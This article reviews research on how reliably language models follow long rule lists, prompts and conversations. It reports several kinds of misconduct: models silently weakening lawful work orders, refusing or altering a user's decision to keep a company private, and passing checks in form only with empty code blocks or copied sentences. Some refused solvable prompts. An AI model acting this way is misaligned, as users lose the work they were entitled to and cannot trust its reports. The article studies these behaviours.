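Models followed each rule in the next table at least 98% of the time when it was the only rule in the list. The second column gives the average over lists of all lengths.

| Rule | Alone | Average, 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list with an exact number of items | 99% | 67% |
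| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Put at least a given number of words in every sentence | 98% | 53% |
| Make the sentences' initials spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each with enough sentences | 100% | 40% |

Reliability falls least for rules that a model can satisfy with one decision and fastest for rules that depend on the whole text. Over the full set of 36, rules about counts and sentence order lost their original reliability twice as fast as rules about particular words or letters. A rule against using a word also applies to the whole text, but a model can often follow it without trying, because it had no reason to use the word.

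Vasileva explains the ranking by a gap between understanding a rule and maintaining it. Each program check gives a partial score as well as a verdict, so a 48-word text fails a rule that asks for 50 words but scores about 96%. The gap is the average partial score minus the share of answers that pass. For the rule against using any word twice, the partial score averaged 79%, but only 28% of texts passed. For required words, the gap was 2 points. Compliance tended to decline faster on longer lists for rules with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.58 in absolute value.

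A model can get a high partial score without understanding the rule, though. Most words in a short text occur only once anyway, so a model that ignored the rule against repeating words would still score well. The gap may instead reflect how many chances a model has to break each rule. A 50-word text gives it many chances to repeat a word, while a required table is either there or not.

Neither explanation covers every rule. Models avoided a forbidden letter 47% of the time when that was the only rule, and 45% of the time on lists of eight or more rules. In 71% of the genuine failures, the first forbidden letter appeared in the first fifth of the text. A model apparently either used the letter almost at once or avoided it to the end, and extra rules did little to change that. An earlier version of the study, which Vasileva presented at ICML, covered 30 rule types and 14 models and ranked the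 categories differently, with compliance falling fastest on rules that require reasoning about several items. The contrast with simple word rules appears in both versions, but the order of the other categories seems to depend on which rules are included.

### When two rules conflict

People who add to a list over months can easily end up with two rules that no answer can satisfy together. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with such conflicts to see which rule the models would give up. Their choices were consistent. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% to 100% of the time and followed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. When one rule banned digits and others required numbers, they followed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and the number rules at most 4%. When one rule required sentences of alternating length and another required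 sentences that grew steadily longer or shorter, they followed the first 56% of the time and the second 7%.

So models don't always favour bans over requirements, or the reverse. Vasileva suggests that models prefer a concrete word to an abstract prohibition, find leaving something out easier than putting it in, and favour whatever is closer to natural prose. These explanations came after the results, and some comparisons rest on only three prompts. The pattern persisted in longer lists. With two to six compatible rules added around the letter conflict, models included the required word 82% to 89% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 4% of the time. If the email's list contains a hidden conflict like this, the model will probably break the same rule nearly every time, and rewording that rule won't help as long as the other one stays.

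### Following a rule in form only

Some answers passed the program checks without doing what a person would have wanted. One rule required an exact number of code blocks, the shaded boxes that display program code, but did not require them to contain anything. In 82% of the answers that passed, the model produced empty blocks, and for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 the figure was 100%.

Vasileva gives the example of a rule that sentence lengths must form a palindrome, with the first sentence as long as the last, the second as long as the second-to-last, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences, counted the words, and corrected a sentence that was one word too long. Its final text still failed because two of the three pairs differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences and a middle one, then copying the first three in reverse order. This is a single prompt, but 83%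 of Llama 405B's passes on this rule relied on copying.

Everyday bans can also make answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rules such as using no commas or no bullet points. They complied in 94% and 96% of cases on average, but the study reports that the quality of the compliant answers collapsed, which a per-rule compliance rate doesn't measure.

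### How far the test itself lowers the scores

Lists of these rules were bound to fail early because models often broke a rule even when it was the only one. Vasileva chose rule types that a program could check and tuned their settings in pilot runs, aiming for models to follow each rule between 20% and 80% of the time when it was alone. Many of the final rules turned out easier than that, but the average for a single rule was still only about 71%. The rules also included some that people writing customer emails don't ask for, such as palindromic sentence lengths.

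Some of the failures also have little to do with keeping track of rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures on the forbidden-letter rule, 443 were refusals whose explanation contained the letter. Most models also had only 4,096 tokens for their whole output, which reasoning models could use up before finishing the answer. When Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus 16,384 tokens, it rose from tenth place to second, while the other models in the main ranking kept the smaller allowance. In a separate run with a larger allowance, DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three rules to five, as large a change as any Vasileva obtained by asking models to plan, revise or try again. The ranking of the models is therefore less trustworthy than the general downward trend.

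The program checks made mistakes too. An audit of an earlier set disputed 10% of its reported failures. The most common problem was a note added after the text. A model would write an essay without the letter "j", then fail because it added a note saying it had avoided the letter "j". The current version scores only the text between two answer markers, which solves the problem for models that use the markers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of its answers, and in the others the program also scored any reasoning the model had written around the text.

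### Seven mixed rules and five thousand words

GPT-5.5 followed every rule less than 50% of the time when given seven mixed rules, but it included 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000 in Arize's rerun of IFScale. Part of the difference comes from scoring. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, so it would fail a test that requires every rule to be followed. To have an even chance of including all the words on a 500-word list, a model would need to include each one 99.86% of the time.

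The two tests disagree even when they use the same measure. GPT-5.5's per-rule rate was 53% on lists of 12 mixed rules and 99% on lists of 5,000 required words. The number of rules alone can't explain this gap. The tests also differ in how much the rules restrict one another. A model that has forgotten a required word can add a sentence containing it, and every word already in the report still counts. In a mixed list, that extra sentence may make the sentence count wrong, break the alphabetical order of the sentences and push the text past its word limit. Kutomanov designed the word-replacement test to avoid these conflicts.

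Eliav's essays fall between the two extremes, since most of their rules concerned single words but a few fixed the length and layout.

The email's list probably has a similar mix of rules. Suppose 36 of the 40 rules are bans and one-off requirements, each of which the model follows 99.9% of the time. The other four concern length and layout, and the model follows each of those 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, 40% of the emails will follow all 40 rules. Making the model perfect on the 36 easy rules would raise that to 41%. Improving the four hard ones to 95% instead would raise the share of flawless emails to 79%.

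## What happens as the prompt, the answer and the conversation grow longer?

Most of the tests so far put little in the prompt besides the rules and a short request. Someone who uses the 40-rule list at work may also paste in a contract, ask for a twenty-page report instead of an email, or keep adding requests to a conversation that began last week. People call all three "long context", but they cause different problems. A long prompt surrounds the rules with other text, while a long answer gives the model more places to break them. A long conversation does both, and usually adds new rules and the model's own earlier replies.

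### Long prompts

Kutomanov reviews three early tests of whether a model could find a fact in a long text. In "Lost in the Middle", Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the fact was at the beginning or end of the input. RULER added harder searches, such as finding several facts at once. Developers claimed that all 17 models tested could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only half still did well at that length. NoLiMa removed the words that the question and the relevant passage had in common, so a model had to connect them by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested were less than half as accurate as they were on short texts.

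Current models do much better, at least when the question names what to look for. In the second experiment of *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could know from its training. Models answered questions about extracts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts. Beyond that, recall depended on the model and the layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text but 82% to 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 67% to 87%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 93% to 100%.

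Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements, which is closer to what a check involves. One question was whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gave 412 thousand. The models rarely agreed with the false statements at any length, but they declined to answer more often as the text grew longer. Haiku declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000. Giving no verdict is better than saying a broken rule was followed, but it still misses the fault.

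Eliav tested long texts and long rule lists separately, so the results don't show whether a model would obey a rule placed within the encyclopedia. A model's ability to find a fact there may not predict this, because a question tells the model what to look for, whereas it has to apply a rule without being reminded. In a test called DriftBench, models broke rules that they could still recite. Wu, Hee and colleagues compared models' scores on their own test of long answers, described next, with the same models' scores on RULER. The correlation was 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000, but the comparison included only five models, so even the higher figure could be due to chance.

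More direct evidence is limited and mostly concerns older models. In *LongWeave* (2025), long answers got worse as the input grew, especially for tasks that combined long source material with detailed guidelines. In 30% of the errors the paper classified, the model carried out only some of the instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites another test, LIFBench, as showing that models follow instructions less well as the context grows.

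### Long answers

Some rules are harder to keep in a long answer even if the model never gets worse at following them. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of obeying a ban in each sentence, independent of the others. It will write a 15-sentence email without a violation 98.5% of the time, but a 400-sentence report only 67% of the time. To show that a model gets worse as its answer grows, a test has to compare early and late parts of the same answer.

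Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, asked models to write documents of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with many sections, such as a diary with an entry for every week or a design for a 100-floor skyscraper. Each prompt had five rules about single places (an aerial gym on floor 34), one about a range (a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9) and one that recurred (a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th). Models followed the rules less and less often after about 4,000 tokens. They did best on the single-place rules and much worse on the recurring ones. GPT-4o mini had the highest overall score in the 16,000-token version, at 33%.

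Many of these failures came from sections that the models never wrote. Qwen2-72B completed 94% of the sections in the shorter version and 66% in the longer one. GPT-4o often wrote a few sample sections and stopped. Wu and colleagues also report a score that counts only the rules for sections the model wrote. On that score, all 11 models tested at both lengths did better in the longer version. Stopping early can raise this score by leaving out the late sections, where the rules are hardest to keep, so the result doesn't show that length helped. Still, forgetting alone can't explain the lower totals for longer documents.

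A newer test found the same problem in a more extreme form, though again mostly with older models. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sent each request five times and asked for as many as 500 sections. When asked for 100, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Stopping early seems to be partly a habit, because changing how a model chose its tokens, without retraining it, made its answers 148% longer on average. Newer models can write far more without this change, as GPT-5.5 did in Arize's rerun of IFScale.

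Almost all of the rules in both tests concern particular sections, so neither test shows much about how models follow a rule that must hold throughout, such as a warm tone or a ban on exclamation marks. The recurring rules in *LongGenbench* are the most similar to such a rule, and models had the most trouble with those.

### Long conversations

The early tests of conversations added rules as the conversation went on. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval to three turns in eight languages, adding a rule at the second turn and another at the third. All 14 models did worse with each turn, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 88% to 71%. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used conversations of up to 20 turns about a set of images. Between questions, the user added up to six lasting rules, such as starting every sentence with "S" or keeping each reply to four sentences.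 The per-rule rate, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

The number of rules grew along with the conversation, so much of the decline could come from the added rules alone rather than from forgetting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every rule when only one was in force and 74% of them when there were six.

Xu and colleagues varied the two separately. In conversations of four to ten turns, their 14 models followed each rule about equally often regardless of the conversation's length, and followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the latest one. However, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies in these conversations, so a weaker model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

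*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in much longer conversations, with each model continuing from its own replies. The researchers extracted rules from real chats, then removed any that were subjective, that rarely applied or that models followed without being told. This left 1,446 rules, including "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They then built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a simulated person asked about everyday activities. The score at each turn is an all-rules rate, the share of replies that followed every rule then in force. The table shows how far this rate fell between the first turn and the last.

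| How the rules arrived | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The abstract gives a smaller drop for one rule, "exceeding 11%", which seems to describe the best model and not the average. The 63% figure for rules added later partly reflects the growing number of rules, since those conversations began with one and ended with three. But after the third rule was added, models did worse in these conversations than in the ones that had three rules from the start, so spreading the rules out seems to hurt performance as well.

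In another version, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A model can therefore still follow a new rule late in a long conversation, and its accuracy seems to depend on how much text has accumulated since the rule appeared. After each replacement, though, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start, perhaps because replies written under the old rules were still in the context.

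For models with a small context limit, some of the decline occurred because the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule, when a conversation outgrew the limit. This can't explain the 27% fall in accuracy in the random mix, where every active rule had appeared within the last 15 turns.

The scores come from a model judge, GPT-oss-120B. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers that other models had written to follow or break a given rule. It flagged 98.8% of the violations but also 11.5% of the answers meant to comply. At that rate, false alarms could make a model that always follows three rules appear to follow all three only 69% of the time. But they lower the scores at every turn, so they are unlikely to have caused the decline.

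SEQUOR did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. Other studies spread the details of a task over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that this lowered performance by 39% on average, mainly because models guessed at the missing details and then relied on their guesses. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found a similar loss of 36 points across eight newer models, though GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in all of that paper's multi-turn coding tests. Those tests scored the finished task, not whether the model kept following a standing rule, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could follow a list of 40 rules.

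### Does repeating the rules help?

A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation may have lost track of it, or may never have been able to follow it. To distinguish these cases, Epstein and colleagues reran the same conversations with all the rules repeated at the end of the input. They report that the share of rules followed rose by 22.3 points on average.

| Model | Rules where the user gave them | Also repeated at the end | Failures removed |
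|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 86% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 97% | 89% |

The last column divides the gain by the original share of broken rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could follow nearly all the rules once they were repeated, so most of its failures came from losing track of them. Half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures remained, which suggests that it also had trouble following the rules together. The repetition moved the rules closer, gathered scattered rules into one list and stated each of them twice. Someone with a long email thread would get all three benefits by pasting in the list again, so separating them matters more for explaining the effect than for using it.

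Repeating the instruction also worked best in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which tested instructions about how a model should carry out its work. Models complied 26% of the time when an instruction was in the description of a software tool and 65% of the time when it was repeated. But compliance depended more on what the instruction asked for, which explained four times as much of the variation as its placement did.

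Models in one study followed a formatting rule less often when the prompt also gave them a second task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with one formatting rule from the IFEval benchmark, then added a second task such as trivia, arithmetic or summarizing a news article. The models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time with no second task, and 67% to 72% of the time with five arithmetic problems added. The drop was largest for rules about how to end the response. Adding one arithmetic problem made DeepSeek-V3.1 50 percentage points less likely to finish with a required phrase, while all three models followed bans on particular words almost as often as before. The study used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the contrast between types is more reliable than any single figure.

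Mittal then separated the rule from the surrounding prose, put it under a heading in capital letters, and ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no second task. The reminder may not account for the whole increase, because the rule's placement and heading also changed, and the new prompt left out the original writing task, so the model had one job instead of two.

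Another experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of the reminder. Mittal combined one to five rules with up to three arithmetic problems, with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts, so a 20-point change may be only two answers. Adding "remember to follow all the rules above" is therefore a weak substitute for repeating a list of 40 rules.

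### Why compliance falls with length

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. One is that the rules get a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so any weight on new tokens leaves less for the rules. If all tokens had equal weight, an 800-token list of rules would get 80% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 4% in a context of 20,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this law, in which the share falls as 1/*t* for a context of *t* tokens. It also reports a causal experiment that supports fading attention as the reason models drift away from a system prompt.

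Attention in real models is less even than the law assumes. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share of attention that one small component of LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level within each turn. Dilution alone would have made it fall steadily with every token. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* points out that attention weights are also an imperfect guide to influence, because some tokens attract a lot of weight but carry little information from the prompt.

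Another explanation is interference, where similar or outdated text makes it harder for the model to use the right text. Kutomanov describes a test of this by Wang and Sun, in which a model read a stream of changing values and had to give the latest value for each item. With the length of the input fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports that adding discussion that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Compared with no such discussion, accuracy was 5.6 points lower when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and 8.1 points lower when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. If the same holds for style rules, a rule that someone suggested and then withdrew could keep interfering.

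The remaining explanation is that recent turns, especially the model's own, influence the next reply. A reply that breaks a rule stays in the context as an example of how to answer, and it is closer to the next reply than the rule is. Two studies tested the influence of earlier replies by replacing or removing them. *MT-Eval* (2024) compared models that continued from their own replies with models that continued from correct ones, and found that accumulated errors often led to further errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the model's past replies from multi-turn mathematics problems and found that keeping them made performance worse. In some cases, a detail the model had invented early on carried through to the final answer.

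These explanations are compatible, and repeating the rules at the end could help under any of them. If dilution is the main problem, repeating the list should be enough. But if the model is copying its own earlier lapses, the old drafts will still be in the conversation after the list is repeated, so it may work better to start a new conversation with the full list and only the material the next email needs.

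## Do the results hold for the rule lists used in real work?

Researchers chose most of the rules in these tests because a program could check them. The lists people use at work come from complaints, company policies and past mistakes, and they can grow quickly. Illingworth (2026), in *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI*, quotes a company report on Anthropic's standing instructions for its AI agents. The number of instructions rose from a few hundred in July 2025 to 8,500 a year later, though no single model is likely to read all of them at once.

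Rules written for work are often conditional ("if the customer mentions a refund, link to the refund policy"). Some are vague ("sound confident"), and some conflict with each other ("keep it short" and "answer every question in full"). Earlier tests mostly avoided such rules. Canaverde and colleagues took their rules from real chats but removed those that were subjective or rarely applied.

### Prompts from real applications

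Models also often break at least one rule in the lists used in real work, which don't include artificial rules about palindromes or forbidden letters. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on 707 prompts from 50 real agent applications. The prompts average 1,717 tokens and contain about 12 rules each. The best model followed every rule in fewer than 30% of the prompts. Models did worse on longer prompts and had particular trouble with conditional rules and rules about using software tools.

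*AdvancedIF* (2025) tests models on complex single requests, details carried over from earlier turns, and rules in a system prompt. Experts wrote the criteria for judging the answers. The paper also describes training models with such criteria.

*AdvancedIF* can be scored in more than one way. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which ran part of the test on small models, reports both the share of answers that met every criterion and the share of criteria met across all answers. In the second measure, an answer with ten criteria counts twice as much as one with five. Neither *AdvancedIF* nor *AGENTIF* seems to have results for the strongest models of 2026, so *AGENTIF*'s figure of under 30% probably understates what current models can do.

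In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models for business use on 600 questions from the internal benchmark of their employer, Yellow.ai, which sells AI to businesses. Each prompt gave the model one of five roles, such as IT support agent, with rules on tone, format, procedure and which subjects to discuss. It also included document extracts that the model had to use in its answer. A model judge counted the fewest violations for GPT-5 (660, or 1.1 per answer) and the most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (1,330, or 2.2 per answer).

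These totals give neither a per-rule rate nor an all-rules rate, and the paper's accuracy scores don't show how the violations were spread across answers. Tripathi and colleagues define a correct answer as one that is accurate and follows all instructions, and they report that 88% of GPT-5's answers were correct. If the judge applied that definition literally, all 660 violations were in the other 72 answers, about nine in each. More likely, the judge didn't apply many of the rules when it assessed accuracy.

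The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also took the test and came third. The researchers chose it because it agreed most closely with human judgments in a trial, but it may still have favoured its own answers. Comparing results from the same model avoids some of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash committed 1,202 violations without a reasoning trace and 1,094 with one, a reduction of 9%.

### Rules that don't apply

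Suppose the 40-rule email list includes ten conditional rules, and none of their conditions holds for today's email. The model follows 24 of the other 30 rules. Its per-rule rate is 80% if we leave out the ten conditional rules, 85% if we count them as followed, and 60% if we count them as broken. If we count them as broken, even an email that follows all 30 of the other rules can't get a perfect score.

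*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) shows how this can happen in practice. The study scored code by Claude models against criteria based on SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect data. One criterion required security settings on cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Claude Opus 5 wrote a login service that used no cookies. Graders had marked older models as failing this criterion in the same situation, but the grader for Opus 5 judged that it did not apply. The same code scored 89% under the first convention and 96% under the second.

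A model can also apply a conditional rule when it shouldn't. If it links to the refund policy in every email, it will pass a test that includes only emails about refunds. A proper test needs at least one customer email that mentions a refund, where the reply should include the link, and one that doesn't, where the reply should leave it out.

Conditional rules also make an empty self-check look more accurate. If most customers never mention refunds, a model that always marks the refund rule as followed will usually be right, even if it never checks what the customer wrote.

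This makes it hard to compare real lists with program-checked tests of the same length. In IFScale, Eliav's essays and Vasileva's study, every rule applied to every answer, so 40 rules gave a model 40 chances to fail. A company's list of 40 might have 25 rules that apply to one email and 32 that apply to the next. Having fewer rules to follow makes the list easier, but the model must also work out which ones apply, which the program-checked tests don't measure. In Kutomanov's word-replacement results, accuracy depended heavily on how often the rules applied, which suggests that the number of rules is a poor guide to difficulty.

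### Rules in a coding project

Programmers often keep standing rules in a file that a coding agent reads before it starts work, then add more rules as they ask for changes. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects that work this way, each with 5 to 10 turns of requests. The rules cover things such as file names, function length, the language of comments, and whether the agent must write a plan or run tests before changing anything.

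Wen and colleagues used models to expand single requests into longer projects and add rules to them, based partly on examples from real use. Seventeen students then inspected the results and discarded projects with unclear or conflicting instructions. The remaining projects therefore resemble real ones in form, but their instructions are clearer and more consistent than those in many real projects.

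The paper reports an average of 91 rules per project, but the agent never has to follow that many at once. Projects run for seven turns on average, with about 13 rules to check at each turn. The rule file starts with at most eight rules, and each request adds or changes at most two, so most of the 91 appear to be the same rules checked again at later turns.

The table shows results for five of the 11 models, all of which ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

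| Model | Per-rule rate, turns 1–2 | Per-rule rate, turns 9–10 | All-rules rate, turns 1–2 | All-rules rate, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 67.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Over all turns, GLM-5.2 did best, following 80.4% of the rules overall and every rule in 12.7% of turns. Several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10, so differences between projects may explain part of the decline. Rules also accumulate over the turns, which by itself lowers the share of turns in which a model follows every rule.

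Scoring errors lower the all-rules rate further. Wen and colleagues used program checks for some rules and model judges that could inspect the project for others. Both methods agreed with human checkers about 92% of the time. If half of the errors marked a followed rule as broken, the checks would wrongly fail about one followed rule in 20. An agent that followed all 13 rules would then get a perfect score only about half the time, assuming the errors were independent. Scoring errors can't explain rates near zero, but they mean the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

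The models failed to follow similar types of rules to those in Vasileva's study. They almost always saved files in the right place and with the right character encoding. They did much worse on exact quantities, consistent naming across the project, and carrying out several steps in a required order.

In 98% of projects, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program that ran, and 90% of the requested features worked, but the model followed every rule in only 8.7% of turns. Someone trying out the program would miss most of the broken rules, because many of them concern how the agent worked or laid out the code.

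The software around a model also affects how well it follows rules. When Wen and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 in another coding agent, OpenCode, its all-rules rate fell from 12.7% to 6.7%. Models also kept following rules from the project's rule file more steadily than rules from the user's messages, so Wen and colleagues recommend putting important rules in the file. But the test did not place the same rules in both locations, so part of the difference could come from the rules themselves.

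### Old rules and conflicting rules

Models in *MTAC-IFBench* had more trouble with a rule that replaced an earlier one than with an entirely new rule. But Canaverde and colleagues had found that accuracy recovered each time a user replaced the only rule in a conversation. The results may differ because a coding project still contains files written under the old rule, and the agent may copy those files or fail to update them.

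A rule file can also fall out of date when programmers change their habits without editing it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests failed in 17 of those runs.

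On a test of rule-following, 90.1% would be a good result, but Wu treats it as a fault because the file the agents followed no longer described how the project worked. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the project in 79 of 80 runs and still followed the file, so a model can report a problem accurately without acting on it.

Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, giving existing code precedence over the file. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. Wu attributes the original behaviour to training, in which models learn to rank tool output below instructions. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output.

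Models are less dependable at choosing which instruction to follow when two conflict. Companies often rely on system prompt rules taking priority over user requests. In *Control Illusion*, Han, Baldwin and colleagues tested six models, which struggled to apply this ranking consistently. For the email, it is safer to state which rule takes priority ("if answering every question takes more than 200 words, go over the limit") than to leave the model to choose.

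### Deciding against a rule

A model may break a rule because it lost track of it, because it couldn't satisfy it along with the others, or because of what the rule asks for. In the last case, we can say that the model decided against the rule, meaning that it would have followed an equally difficult rule with more agreeable content. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions. Repeating a rule can help a model that lost track of it, but is less likely to help one that decided against it. A model that decided against a rule might also pass its own draft in a self-check, because breaking the rule looks like an improvement.

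Models sometimes object openly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 prompts with instructions meant to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 objected to the instruction but completed the task in 17 cases and refused in eight. GPT-5 objected but complied in five and refused in 16. The other four models almost never did either. An open objection may annoy users, but they at least learn that the model disagrees with the instruction.

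AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested whether models change users' instructions without saying so. The study gave 15 models 145 lawful work orders from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a staff policy. A model was supposed to write what the user asked for or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

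Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, led by Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The percentages for the two Claude models are out of all 145 prompts. Among complete cases, their rates were 46.3% and 35.8%, which implies that about 11 results for Opus and 25 for Fable were missing or unusable.

Differences between business areas are some evidence that these silent changes were not ordinary slips. In legal work, the two Claude models made them in 71% of cases, compared with 20% for the other models. In human resources, healthcare operations and finance, the Claude models made them about two-thirds of the time and the others 5% to 7% of the time. If the models were only losing track of instructions, there is no obvious reason why this would happen most often in areas where bad advice can cause serious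 harm. However, the 145 prompts were spread over 12 areas, so each of these Claude figures is based on only about 24 answers.

The results depend on how the study distinguished silent changes from normal drafting. Suppose the order says that payment is due in 15 days, and the draft adds "unless the parties agree otherwise in writing". Readers might disagree about whether this weakens the terms or is standard legal wording. The difference between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it could come from a judge that scored one drafting style more harshly. An accidental omission can also look the same as a deliberate one in the finished document.

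AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the result. MIT Technology Review lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells AI to large companies and develops its own Palmyra models. Writer therefore competes with the companies whose models did badly. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study with their own prompts and judges, particularly because the choice of 145 work orders could favour some models over others.

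*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports earlier complaints of similar behaviour from users who said Claude worked against them, especially in machine learning research. Anthropic attributed the problem to excessive caution. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research while the model is in use, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. These complaints make AlShikh's result more plausible, but they concern different tasks and can't show how common silent changes are.

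Earlier conversation, as well as caution, may lead a model to replace a user's decision with a different one. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), models spent a ten-turn conversation helping a founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the email announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume the sale later, and in 45 the model withheld the email or refused. Staying private isn't obviously dangerous, so the earlier conversation probably influenced the models more than any concern about harm. The test used one story, so the exact rates may not apply to other requests.

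AlShikh also questioned the Claude models about 65 of their silent changes, over four turns each. In 75.4% of cases, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of why the model made the change, because a model may give in to a user who keeps accusing it. They would be stronger evidence if the models made no such admissions when asked the same questions about drafts that had followed the order exactly.

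## Can a model tell whether its own text breaks a rule?

A self-check can improve an email only if the model first detects which rules the draft breaks. Detecting a violation and correcting it are separate abilities.

*When Instructions Multiply* compares program checks with a model judge, which gives a simple test of whether a model can detect broken rules. When answers had to follow ten rules, the program checks passed 21.3% of them and the judge passed 65.7%. With five rules, the program checks passed 57.4% and the judge passed 81.5%. The judge was GPT-4o, and it was apparently grading its own answers, because the program figures match GPT-4o's own results on the test.

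The judge's main error was to miss violations. With ten rules, about 79 of every 100 answers broke at least one. Even if the judge passed all 21 good answers, it must also have passed at least 44 of the 79 faulty ones, or 56%. With five rules, it must have passed at least 24 of 43, about the same share. The gap between the judge and the programs therefore grew mainly because longer lists produced more faulty answers. But faulty answers should have been easier to catch with ten rules, because each broke about 1.9 rules on average, compared with 1.3 with five.

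Rules that require counting are the most likely cause of the judge's errors, though the paper doesn't break the errors down by rule. GPT-4o most often broke rules about the number of characters or sentences, so these must account for many of the violations that it then missed. In one example, the prompt asked for a blog post about sleep with exactly two bullet points, and GPT-4o wrote at least four. Counting requires going through the text item by item, and a judge that gives its verdict straight away has no chance to do that.

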